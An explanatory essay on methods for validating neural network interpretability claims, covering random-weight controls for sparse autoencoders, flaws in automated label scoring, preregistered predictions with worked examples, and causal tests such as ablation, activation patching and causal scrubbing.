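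In one of their examples, a feature from a random network fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model labelled it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. The label is false, but a reader who saw only the label would have no reason to suspect that the network was random.

Heap and colleagues then measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while most features in random models responded to only one or a few. Some features in trained models also responded to many tokens and still had accurate labels, which rarely happened in random models. This measure distinguished trained models from random ones where the usual scores did not, although the team calls it preliminary.

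The method of randomizing also matters. The team made some controls by drawing random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones, and made others from the models' actual starting weights. On several measures, the controls with redrawn weights came closer to the trained models. A researcher who used only starting weights might therefore get better results on the trained model than on her controls partly because trained weights are larger or smaller overall.

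A method can also pass a random-weight control. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a way to find features in a model's raw activations without training an autoencoder. The team tried to find 175 features in a random-weight version of each of three language models, and found none in two of them and 11 in the third. They used only one random network per model, so under the formula above p could not be lower than 1/2 for any single score. But a method that would find features anywhere should have found far more than 11 out of 525.

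### Autoencoders with random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the autoencoder instead of the network. They worked mainly with a trained network, Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. In one version, the feature directions were fixed at random values, and training could change only when each feature fired. In another, a random calculation largely determined when each feature fired, and training could adjust the feature's threshold and direction. In a third, training could move the directions, but only within about 37 degrees of their random starting points.

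| Autoencoder | Rebuilding the activations | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions near their random start | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Directions fully random | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Firing patterns random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Higher values are better, and the two columns are for two common autoencoder designs. The editing test checks whether changing the features can alter a single fact, for instance so that the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. Labels also scored nearly as well when the directions stayed near their random starting values (0.88, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary autoencoder).

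Most of these near-ties involve the version whose directions could move, which makes them less damaging than they first appear. A direction that has moved 37 degrees from its start can have 36% of its squared length in a learned component. The fully random versions did clearly worse at rebuilding and editing, so those two measures detect part of what training contributes.

One test checks whether a single feature can identify a concept, such as positive sentiment or a programming language. It did not distinguish an autoencoder with fully random directions from an ordinary one, as both scored 0.70. Each autoencoder had 73,728 features, and with that many to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

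Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 features, some common and some rare, and combined about 20 at a time. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations quite well while missing most of the features that produced them. The artificial features occurred independently, unlike those in real text, so the percentages may not apply to language models.

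### What the defenders reply

Many interpretability researchers accepted these findings but disputed what they imply. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, commenters on the work by Heap and colleagues blamed the scoring. One pointed out that features firing on a single token are the easiest to label, because "activates on this token" is a simple hypothesis to test. A random network has many such features, so its average score is high. The same commenter argued that no autoencoder would find a feature that tracks a token's position in the text in a random network. Another was willing to bet that well-trained features from random networks are much worse than those from real models.

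Commenters also noted that Anthropic had run this kind of control in its first paper on autoencoders, in 2023. In a random one-layer model, Anthropic found many single-token features and others it could not interpret. Heap and colleagues cite a similar contrast from chess, where autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained models than from random ones.

The defenders are largely right, and neither team of critics disagrees. Heap and colleagues say they do not claim that autoencoders miss what trained models have learned, and Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on autoencoders. But the defenders' reply gives up the scores as evidence for the features. If a random network can earn a high average label score with single-token features, such a score does not show that researchers have found something the model learned.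 They have to show that for particular features. For "legal language", they could check whether the unit responds more to "the" in a contract than to "the" in a news report. A unit that responds only to particular words, such as "tenant" and "lessor", would not show this difference.

Heap and colleagues observe that even a random network performs a simple computation, since it passes on the structure of its input, and that an autoencoder might describe this correctly. On that view, a feature for "Stark" in a random network is real but badly labeled. A random network is a fair control for the claim that a model has learned an abstract concept, but not for the claim that its activations distinguish one word from another.

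### Scoring labels automatically

An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers now use language models for most of the labelling and scoring. The usual method derives from 2023 work by Bills and colleagues at OpenAI. One language model reads texts that activate a unit and writes a label. A language model then uses the label to predict how strongly the unit will activate on each token of other texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

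Scoring a label by how well it predicts activations is a real test, but the result depends on the texts, as it did in the experiment with BERT by Bolukbasi and colleagues. A label written from a collection of contracts could predict activations well on other contracts and fail on rulebooks. The obvious control is to score the label again on texts from a different collection.

Later researchers devised fuzzing, a method that takes less compute. They give the scorer, a language model, the label and a passage with some tokens marked, and it classifies whether the marked tokens fit the label. The feature fired on the marked tokens in some passages, while in the rest it did not fire and a program chose which tokens to mark.

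Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, asked how well one could do on this test without looking at the label. Chen wrote a rule that only counts marks and tested it on 500 features of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, using data from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores labels and their scores. The rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on the two kinds of passage, so guessing gives 0.5.

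Chen's rule answers "no" if a passage has exactly the number of marks that the website's program gives to passages where the feature does not fire, and "yes" otherwise. This works because the program marks the two kinds of passage differently. Where the feature fires, it marks only the tokens with at least 30% of the passage's highest activation. Where the feature does not fire, it marks as many tokens as are active at any strength, on average, in the passages where it does. More tokens are active than reach the 30% threshold, so the passages where the feature does not fire get more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

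This comparison favours the rule, because Chen gave it a number that the program calculates from activations the language models never saw. Chen therefore tried a second rule, which has only the marks in a set of passages and takes the highest count as the sign of a "no". In a preregistered test on 500 new features, this second rule scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. The extra number therefore explains some of the gap on GPT-2 but not all of it. On a small sample from Gemma, the comparison was inconclusive.

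The original correlation method has a similar weakness. OpenAI's test sets combine the passages that most strongly activate a neuron with random ones, and its files list the five strongest first. Chen predicted high activation throughout those five passages and none anywhere else. Over 400 neurons, the average correlation was 0.227, compared with 0.160 when GPT-4 made predictions from the labels. GPT-4 did not have the passages in this order, so it could not have used this shortcut. But the result shows how high a predictor can score by knowing only which passages strongly activate a neuron, and not which words in them do.

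### Whether the scorers read the label

A test can contain a shortcut that the models being tested don't use. Chen rebuilt the fuzzing passages so that the number and position of the marks no longer hinted at the answer. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, as it should, but the accuracy of one language model, Llama 3.1, changed by only 0.001, so Llama had apparently not been counting marks. The other language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have used a different clue. The program had marked the middle token in most passages where the feature fired, and Gemini was 24 percentage points less likely to say "yes" when that token was unmarked, though such passages may simply be harder to judge.

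Shuffling the labels is a more direct check. The researcher gives each feature a label that belongs to another feature and scores it again. If the score hardly falls, the label contributed little to it. Chen did this with fresh passages cut at random points, so that the position of the strongest activation gave no clue. A commercial model called Jev predicted activations with an average correlation of 0.331 using the right labels and 0.013 using shuffled ones. For a small open model, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. Both models were clearly using the labels, though neither predicted the activations very well.

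Chen proposes to count a score as evidence for a label only if, on the same passages, it beats every rule that ignores the label and the score with a shuffled label does not. By this standard, the 0.838 score on Neuronpedia is not evidence for the labels, even though the labels may be good and the language models may have used them.

Rankings of autoencoders based on such scores may still be correct, because a shortcut that raises every score by a similar amount leaves the order unchanged. Chen tested for harm to the rankings and found none. When Jev scored 49 features on the website's passages and again on the fresh ones, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.73. However, the test was not very sensitive. When Chen planted a misleading clue on half of the features, the test missed it in all 200 trials. Chen concludes only that published rankings have not been shown to be wrong.

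Shuffled labels are also easy to beat. If the researcher replaces "legal language" with another feature's label, such as "chess openings", the score will drop sharply even if her own label is only roughly right. A much harder test would be to compare her label with "numbered clauses", which fits the same twenty contracts and could score higher than hers even if a shuffled label doesn't.

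## Writing predictions down before inspecting the model

To choose between "legal language" and "numbered clauses", the researcher needs new texts on which the two labels disagree. But if she decides what counts as success after running the model on them, she can still convince herself of either label. She can prevent this with a registered prediction, which is recorded with its pass mark and a date before anyone produces or sees the relevant data. Medical researchers register clinical trials this way, many psychologists register experiments, and a few interpretability researchers now register their predictions too.

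### One story or ten

Suppose the researcher names one story about a unit in advance and gives it a 20% chance of being true. Her test is one that a true story always passes and a false story passes by luck one time in ten. If the story passes, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives

P(true, given a pass) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.71

Now suppose she looks at the data first, has ten independent stories available, and would report any that fitted. The chance that the true story is among the ten is again 20%. If none of them is true, the chance that at least one fits anyway is

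1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

So a fit raises the chance that the true story is among the ten only to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.65) ≈ 0.28

The story she reports is even less likely to be true, because a false story may fit along with the true one. If all ten stories were equally likely at first and she picks at random from those that fit, her choice has about an 18% chance of being right. A reader who assumes she only ever considered one story will put that chance at 71%.

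This calculation doesn't depend on when she wrote the stories. The result would be just as weak if she had written down all ten beforehand and reported whichever passed. Naming a single story in advance helps because it limits her to one chance, and a public record lets readers know that she had only one.

Her exploration is still useful. If the explanation with an 18% probability passes another one-in-ten test on fresh data, its probability rises to about 69%, almost as high as if she had named it at the start.

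These numbers are invented, and real stories are rarely independent. The main difficulty in practice is that nobody knows how many stories the researcher would have accepted. Even she may not know, because people misremember their predictions once they have seen the outcome.

### Is prediction better evidence in itself?

Since the nineteenth century, philosophers have argued about whether evidence supports a theory more when the theory predicted it than when the theory was built to accommodate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes an early exchange between William Whewell, who thought that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance, and John Stuart Mill, who thought that such successes impressed only "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes later called the special virtue of prediction imaginary. He argued that people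 who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason strengthens the hypothesis, so a mere guess gains no support from being made first.

On the strong view, prediction is better evidence in itself. Ronald Giere argued in 1984 that facts used to build a hypothesis "had no chance of refuting" it, so their fit with it is no evidence for it. Colin Howson answered with a counterexample. Someone draws many tickets from an urn, putting each one back, finds that 30% of the draws are black, and concludes that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black. The data used to build this hypothesis also support it very well.

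Howson's example seems decisive against Giere, and it applies to networks too. If a unit fires on 200 of 1,000 randomly chosen legal passages, the researcher can conclude that it fires on about a fifth of such passages without having predicted anything. She had only one number to estimate, whereas with the twenty contracts she could choose any label that fitted.

On the weak view, a successful prediction is valuable as a sign of something else. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, imagines someone who watches 99 coin tosses, reads back the results and adds that the next toss will be heads. We would give that prediction a probability of about one half. Someone else predicts the same 100 results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. The chance of doing this by luck is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so we would conclude that this person has a reliable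 method and expect the last prediction to be right too.

Maher finds the same reasoning in chemistry. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleyev used gaps in the periodic table to describe three undiscovered elements, and chemists were sceptical. When one of them, gallium, was discovered and matched his description, confidence in the other two rose sharply. Earlier attempts to find patterns among the elements had led nowhere, and gallium was the first good evidence that Mendeleyev's method worked. The increase from 62 known elements to 63 was too small to explain the new confidence by itself.

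Other philosophers think successful prediction indicates something different. In *Preregistration and Predictivism*, Choi describes Marc Lange's variation on the coin example, in which the 99 tosses alternate between heads and tails. We then have about as much reason to trust the person who only watched the tosses as the person who predicted them. Lange concludes that accommodation is weak evidence when the data look like an arbitrary collection. Deborah Mayo instead asks whether a test would probably have exposed a false hypothesis, and predictions usually face such tests. In the calculation above, the one-in-ten chance that a false story passes measures this.

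A prediction does not always have to come before the data. Astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit drifted in a way Newton's theory did not explain. Physicists still counted the drift as strong evidence for Einstein's general relativity, because Einstein had not used it to construct the theory. Critics object that this makes the strength of evidence depend on what a scientist was thinking. John Worrall therefore asks whether constructing the theory required the fact, regardless of what its author had in mind.

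The weak view fits the arithmetic better. It implies that a timestamp gives no extra evidence to an honest researcher who had one hypothesis and tested it on new data, but that it is useful to everyone else. Choi argues that every version of the view that prediction is superior to accommodation gives a reason to register, because readers cannot otherwise tell a prediction from an accommodation presented as one. In one of Choi's examples, a paper reports 20 coin tosses that alternate perfectly, but the registered plan was for 35 tosses, and the researchers had left out the 15 that spoiled the pattern.

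### Registering a prediction about a unit

To test "legal language", the researcher could take these steps.

1. State the mechanism: the unit responds to legal subject matter, whatever the layout.
2. Derive a consequence she can measure: the unit will fire on court judgments without numbered clauses, and will not fire on board game rulebooks that have them.
3. Name the rival that this result would exclude: "numbered clauses" implies the opposite.
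4. Set the pass mark: the unit must fire on at least 400 of 500 judgments and on no more than 25 of 500 rulebooks.
5. Put the plan somewhere public that records the date.
6. Run the test once, on texts that nobody has yet put through the model.
7. Report the result, even if it is a miss.

She also has to define "fire" and say how she will choose the texts, so that she can't adjust either one later. If judgments are like the legal passages in the earlier example, where the unit fired on only one in five, the unit will fire on about 100 of the 500 and she will have to report that her prediction clearly failed. She might then decide that the unit responds specifically to contracts. That could well be true, but it would be a new accommodation that needs its own test.

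The sixth step matters because repeated checking makes false positives more likely. If she tests for an effect that does not exist, checks at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as the result is significant at the 5% level, she will get a false positive about 14% of the time. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) points out that interpretability researchers often monitor or adapt their evaluations as they run, which makes it hard to tell a stable effect from a sampling accident. It proposes statistics that remain valid under repeated checking.

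She also needs to decide how much data to collect. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) shows that a small pilot can predict the budget needed to settle a claim about a mechanism, so researchers can register that budget with the claim. Some claims need a very large budget. Across a population of models, the share of claims left unsettled falls with the square root of the budget, so halving that share takes four times the budget.

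### A mouse in a maze

Alex Turner's team tried an informal version of this in 2023. *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* describes a network trained to guide a mouse through mazes to cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. The team wanted to know where the mouse would go when the cheese was elsewhere, and whether they could steer it by editing the network's activations. Throughout the project, each member recorded predictions "to reduce self-delusion from hindsight bias". Before publishing the results, Turner invited readers to give probabilities and promised to share the findings whether or not they were impressive.

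Readers disagreed widely. One question was whether the team could easily send the mouse to a range of chosen places, in at least three quarters of mazes, by hand-editing a small share of the activations. One reader gave a 75% chance that this was impossible, and another gave 7%. Because these predictions were on record, nobody could plausibly claim later that everyone had known the answer.

Some of the questions were harder to score because they asked whether "we will conclude" something, for instance that the network contained two separate strategies. The answer would depend on the team's judgement as well as on the network, which one reader pointed out by writing "conclude what you want" in the blank for the percentage. Turner's exercise guarded well against hindsight but tested particular mechanisms less strictly.

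### Fifteen hypotheses and 300 new networks

*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, ICML 2026) presents a stricter procedure called the Predict-Intervene-Validate pipeline. Researchers first register a prediction and test it on networks they have not examined. They then alter the supposed mechanism, with controls, and measure the effect. Finally, they check whether the claim holds under new conditions without adjusting any settings.

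Bugaud tried this on small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a state forward. The proposed mechanism involved parts of that state that stay the same whatever the input. On 300 fresh networks, 97.8% of those the registered test picked out were correct (precision), and it found 92.0% of those it should have found (recall). Editing the mechanism broke it in all 393 trials, and the claim also held in all 160 trials at 12.5 times the original scale.

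Bugaud also reports that 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses missed their registered thresholds. Readers need that number to judge the two that passed. If all 15 had been false and each had a one-in-ten chance of passing, two or more would have passed about 45% of the time, so passing a lenient first test would have been weak evidence. The accuracy on 300 networks is far too high to be luck of that kind, and the two later stages add independent evidence.

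The pipeline is for claims about a population of networks. A company that wants to understand one large model cannot train 300 copies of it. The researcher with the "legal language" unit can still adapt the method by sampling new texts instead of new networks, but her conclusion will then apply only to her model.

### Failed predictions about a fly's visual system

Writing predictions down first is most informative when a reasonable prediction fails. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) studied a published set of 50 networks that model the motion-detecting part of a fruit fly's brain. A map of real neurons determines which cell types are connected, and training sets how strong the connections are.

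Flies turn when they see certain stationary stripes that fade gradually from dark to light and then jump back to dark. Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the 50 networks would register motion in the direction in which flies turn, at least 10% as strongly as they responded to a pattern that really moved. The direction also had to reverse when the stripes were mirrored. If each network's direction had been random, 35 or more would have matched the fly only about once in 300 tries. Three networks met the direction and strength requirements for one orientation of the stripes, three met them for the other, and none met them for both. The median response was between 2% and 3% of the response to real motion.

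Dhawan also made predictions about the networks' internal parts. Two families of cells, T4 and T5, are central to motion detection in flies, so Dhawan predicted that silencing them would ruin the motion estimates in every network, but it did so in only 40 of 50. Dhawan also expected T4 and T5 to stay properly tuned in at least 7 of the first 10 networks when cell types outside the known motion pathway were switched off, but they did so in only one. Of the 16 predictions and checks on Dhawan's list, eight failed outright and only two passed without qualification.

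If Dhawan had not written down a prediction, the missing illusion would have been easy to explain away. The networks learned from moving scenes, so training may have suppressed any response to stationary patterns. Dhawan mentions this possibility but says the experiments do not show it to be the cause.

### A ledger of 42 predictions

In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) kept an unusually full record. They trained small language models on web text and watched them learn and then lose the rule that "she" follows a girl's name, as in "Sue cried because she". One model got 94% of the test items right after 925 training steps and almost none by step 3,500. Li and Sreedhar proposed that a model keeps a rule if the training text supports it often enough, and otherwise a more common pattern replaces it, here the general preference for "he".

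The researchers committed each prediction to a version-control system before reading the relevant data. Some predictions could not be scored, either because a measurement failed a check they had set in advance or because an edit to the training text damaged unrelated abilities.

| Subject of the predictions | Passed | Failed | Unscoreable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models keep or lose a rule | 9 | 3 | 0 |
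| Ranking rules by how much support they have | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The model's preference for "she" over "he" | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Removing a rule's support from the training text | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Adding support to the training text | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 22 | 12 | 8 |

Failed predictions changed what Li and Sreedhar concluded. When they replaced "she" with "he" after every girl's name in a collection of children's stories, all three models they trained on the edited stories lost the rule, as predicted. They also predicted that adding supporting sentences to the web text would restore the rule, but it did not, even at three times the density that had been enough in the children's stories. They had written down beforehand that this result would count against them. They now argue that editing the training text can easily destroy a rule but cannot easily restore it.

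Li and Sreedhar classed at least one apparent success as "unscoreable", though such a category could also be used to hide failures. A middle dose of the edit had the predicted effect, but they discarded the result because that dose also damaged other abilities. They also trained 18 more models and have not looked at them, so that they can test two more predictions without hindsight.

Most of these predictions are about what a model learns rather than how it works internally, and the models have only 11.5 million parameters. But readers can see how often the theory was wrong, which is rare in interpretability papers.

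In a smaller 2026 project, failed predictions forced the author to narrow a hypothesis. The original hypothesis was that a language model's activations contain a fact only if the model needs that fact to predict the next token. A model trained on routes through mazes should therefore not keep track of where a route began. Before training the model, the author published the threshold that a probe should do no more than 0.10 better on the trained model than on an untrained one. The difference was 0.15. The author then revised the hypothesis to allow that attention might carry some items forward from the input even if the model doesn't need them, and published two new predictions about web server logs. The model retained the size of the first request, as the revised hypothesis implied, but it also retained a running count of large responses, which the hypothesis ruled out. Only the narrow claim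 about carrying items forward survived, and the author gave it about a 40% chance of surviving the next serious test.

### How a registered prediction can mislead

A private record gives outsiders little evidence that the predictions were written before the results were known. Dhawan wrote the predictions into the experiment scripts and says that no outside party timestamped them. Chen registered decision rules for several of the tests of automatic label scoring and added the outcomes without editing the rules, but planned to release the file only with the code. A version-control record is not conclusive by itself, because the person who makes an entry can set its date. The date is better evidence if an independent website recorded when the entry arrived.

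Psychologists use the term PARKing for preregistering a study after its results are known. It is a particular risk in interpretability, where a researcher can often run an experiment in minutes without telling anyone. Neither Dhawan nor Li and Sreedhar seem likely to have done this, since someone writing predictions afterward would have little reason to include so many that failed.

A pass mark can also be too easy to meet. In the first calculation, if false stories passed half the time instead of one time in ten, a pass would raise the probability that the story is true from 20% to only 33%. If false stories always passed, the probability would stay at 20%.

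In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four numerical pass marks for a complete explanation of a small network that checks whether brackets match. One compared the network's weights with a description built from those same weights, so the difference was bound to be zero. Two others required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of changing parts of the network. McCann's original method for predicting these effects failed, with correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 on five networks. Its replacement adds up gradients along the whole path from the altered activation to the normal one. That sum mathematically equals the effect it is supposed to predict, so the method was certain to pass, apart from rounding error. McCann acknowledges that these three passes only check that the machinery works. The fourth mark, which concerned behaviour, was a real test, and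 the explanation failed it with an error 1.74 times the allowed maximum.

The marks became useful when McCann applied the explanation of one network to others trained separately, because the explanation could now fail. It failed with correlations of 0.52 to 0.69, which led McCann to propose that separately trained networks do the same computation in differently rotated coordinates.

Amending a registered plan is sometimes reasonable. Li and Sreedhar tried to rescue the pronoun rule by adding supporting sentences to the training text. After this failed, they noticed that about a third of the added text had reached the model after it had already lost the rule. They registered a new test in which all of the added text arrived earlier, and dated the amendment after the first failure but before any of the new training runs. The new test also failed, and readers can see both attempts.

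Vague wording causes more trouble, because it lets researchers change a prediction without anyone noticing. Li and Sreedhar had predicted that some unrelated abilities would stay "within noise", but they decided only at scoring time that this meant within 0.05. They chose this threshold before computing the verdict and disclosed the choice. The abilities stayed well inside a narrow range, so the choice probably made no difference, though it could have decided the outcome in a closer case.

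Writing down a prediction before every attempt does not help if the attempts continue until one succeeds. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes an AI agent called HYVE that studies one part of a network at a time. Before each experiment, it writes down a prediction and the result that would refute it. If the prediction fails, HYVE revises the hypothesis and tries again. This is a sensible way to explore, but if a false hypothesis passes one time in ten, an agent that independently tests ten false hypotheses will find support for at least one of them 65% of the time. Users need to know how many attempts the agent made, and should test the final hypothesis once more on data the agent has not used.

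Finally, a prediction can come true for a reason unrelated to the theory. When a striped pattern moves and also swaps black for white at every step, flies respond as though it were moving backward. Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the 50 networks would do the same, and 49 did. But swapping the colours of evenly spaced black and white stripes is the same as sliding them along by half a cycle. The stripes in this test also moved forward by a quarter of a cycle at each step, and the total shift of three quarters forward looks the same as a quarter backward. The networks had correctly detected backward motion, as any working motion detector would, so Dhawan classed the result as "not diagnostic". The third step in the researcher's procedure, naming the rival explanation that the result would exclude, is meant to catch this mistake.

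### What psychologists have learned from registration

Ordinary preregistration has a mixed record in psychology. According to Choi, researchers often deviate from their registered plans, especially in how they choose samples and analyse data. One study estimated that nearly half of the registrations on a major public repository never led to a publication, and that about a quarter went unpublished because the researchers found no clear positive result. Another study found no evidence that preregistration prevents researchers from trying analyses until one is significant, or from presenting a hypothesis they formed afterward as a prediction.

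A journal retracted a 2023 paper by John Protzko and colleagues, which reported that preregistration and other rigorous practices had helped to produce highly replicable findings. Critics had pointed out that the study had no control condition and that the team had not preregistered its main claim about these practices.

The evidence for registered reports is stronger. In this format, reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect data, and the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results. Two comparisons found that registered reports have fewer positive results than studies without registration. Registered reports might test riskier hypotheses, but this would explain the whole gap only if more than 90% of the hypotheses in ordinary studies were true and those studies had more than a 90% chance of detecting a true effect. Choi considers both assumptions implausible.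 The format probably works better because other people check the plan and researchers can publish even if their prediction fails.

Researchers can also ask other people for forecasts. In 2019 the economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt proposed that social scientists routinely collect predictions of a study's results before anyone knows them. Readers could then see whether a finding was as obvious beforehand as it looks afterward, and a null result would be more interesting if most forecasters had expected an effect. Turner's questionnaire collected similar predictions about the maze network. An interpretability team could, with little effort, ask twenty colleagues what will happen when it removes an attention head. The forecasts would show how surprising the result was, but not whether the team's explanation of it is correct.

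Some psychologists object that registration distracts from the larger problem of underdeveloped theories. If a theory only loosely implies a prediction, its supporters can dismiss a failure, and a success does little to support it. Hamilton's theory of the wasps avoided this weakness because its formula gave the share of sons that two mothers should produce. The label "legal language" implies no such number, so the researcher chose 400 judgments out of 500 because it seemed reasonable. If the unit fires on 350, she can fairly ask whether the label is wrong or the threshold was too high. Registration prevents her from changing the threshold unnoticed, but it doesn't establish what the threshold should have been.

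She would need a more exact account of what the unit does, including what the later layers do with its output. Her thousand texts show only when the unit fires, so they cannot provide that account, however carefully she registers the test.

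## Testing an explanation by changing the network

To find out whether the model uses the unit's output, the researcher has to change the unit's activation while the model runs and see what happens.

A researcher has to test an explanation by changing the network, because a network's activations contain a lot of information that the network never uses. In GPT-2, each MLP layer has 3,072 units but sends only 768 numbers on to later layers, and each of those numbers is a weighted sum over the units. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) points out that at least 2,304 of the layer's dimensions therefore have no effect on the output. A probe could find a pattern in those dimensions that perfectly separates contracts from news reports, even though erasing the pattern would not change the network's output.

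*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding from research on human vision. Scientists could decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorized the object.

### Ablation, patching and steering

To ablate the "legal language" unit, the researcher runs the model on a set of contracts and records how well it predicts each next word. She then runs it again with the unit's activation held at zero. If the predictions get worse, something in the model depended on the unit. But zero has no special meaning for most parts of a network, and forcing a part to zero can put the model in a state it never reaches on real text. She could instead use the unit's average activation, or its activation on another text chosen at random.

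*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, recommends replacing a part's activation with its activation on another text. Researchers usually want to know whether the part carries information that matters for a task, not whether the model would work without it. The replacement stays within the part's usual range but is unrelated to the original text.

Activation patching is more selective, because the researcher chooses which information to change. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with famous landmarks. To find where a model looks up a landmark's city, a researcher could do the following:

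1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Louvre prompt, but overwrite one part's activation with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Paris" toward "Rome".
5. Repeat this for the other parts.

For the measurement, researchers usually use logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. Let L be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". The share of the behaviour that the patch restores is

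share = (L with the patch − L on the Louvre prompt) / (L on the Colosseum prompt − L on the Louvre prompt)

Suppose L is 5 on the Colosseum prompt, −3 on the Louvre prompt and 1 with the patch. The share is (1 + 3) / (5 + 3), or 0.5, so this one part accounts for half of the difference. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) uses a similar formula and notes that the result can be below 0 or above 1. A negative share means the patch pushed the model further toward "Paris". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the difference in logits partly because it can reveal parts that push the model away from the right answer.

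The result depends on the pair of prompts. If the researcher replaces the Louvre prompt with the Italian for "The Colosseum is in", she will find the parts that track the language. If she compares "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with the same prompt about Joe Biden, she will find parts that distinguish the two politicians but miss any part that only represents that the answer is a country, because that part has the same activation on both prompts.

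Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, putting an activation from the Louvre prompt into the Colosseum run to see whether it breaks the right answer. Restoring the answer shows that a part is sufficient in that setting, and breaking it shows that the part is necessary. The two tests can give conflicting results when parts A and B both feed into the answer and the researcher patches one at a time.

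| How A and B are connected | Restoring the answer finds | Breaking the answer finds |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs both | Neither | Both |
| Either one is enough | Both | Neither |

A researcher who runs only one of these tests may therefore miss half or all of a mechanism. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for patching models that score answers, offers both tests. It also offers ablation to zero, with a warning that zeros push the model outside its normal activations.

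In steering, a researcher adds or subtracts a multiple of a feature's direction in the model's activations and observes how the output changes, as Anthropic did in its experiments with emotions. This shows what the direction can do at the strength the researcher chose, which may be greater than any that occurs in the model without intervention.

### Causal scrubbing

Ablating one part tests one claim, but a full explanation of a circuit contains many. It specifies what each part computes and implies that everything else is irrelevant. Redwood Research designed causal scrubbing to test all of these claims together. The researcher replaces every activation that should be replaceable if her hypothesis is true, and checks whether the behaviour persists.

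Suppose a small network takes three numbers and answers "true" or "false". The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D answers "true" if either check succeeds. Under this hypothesis, the third number and part C do not affect the answer.

Under this hypothesis, the researcher should be able to use A's activation from (5, 6, 7) while running the network on (8, 0, 4), or the reverse, because the first number is greater than 3 in both. She should also be able to replace C's activation with its value on any input. The procedure starts at the output and works backward. At each part, it picks an input at random from those the hypothesis treats as equivalent, so a single answer may combine activations from many inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should do about as well as before.

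A vague hypothesis can pass easily because it allows few replacements, and the hypothesis that everything matters allows none. Redwood Research therefore suggests starting with a broad hypothesis and gradually making it more specific while watching the network's performance. Redwood tried this on a network that checks whether brackets match and on induction heads in a small language model.

Redwood Research acknowledges that even a specific hypothesis can pass and be wrong, because the procedure tests only whether the hypothesis sorts inputs into the right groups. If part A signalled that the first number was 3 or less, instead of greater than 3, the groups and the result would be the same. The procedure also has to treat every path through the network separately. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) notes that this often makes the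 procedure impractical, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

### Planning a rhyme

In 2025 Anthropic used interventions to study how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had guessed that it wrote word by word without much forethought, and that its features for rhyme and its features for meaning combined only at the end to produce "rabbit".

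The researchers built a substitute for Claude out of learned features, which made it easier to trace how one feature affected another. On this couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. This suggested that Claude had candidate rhymes ready and wrote the line to end with one of them. But the substitute could work differently from Claude, so the researchers treated this explanation as a hypothesis and tested it on Claude itself.

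When researchers suppressed the model's "rabbit" feature, it ended the line of the poem with "habit". When they suppressed the feature for the rhyme instead, it ended the line with "jaguar", as TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reported. They then took 25 random poems and added a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. The model ended the line with the matching word in 70% of cases.

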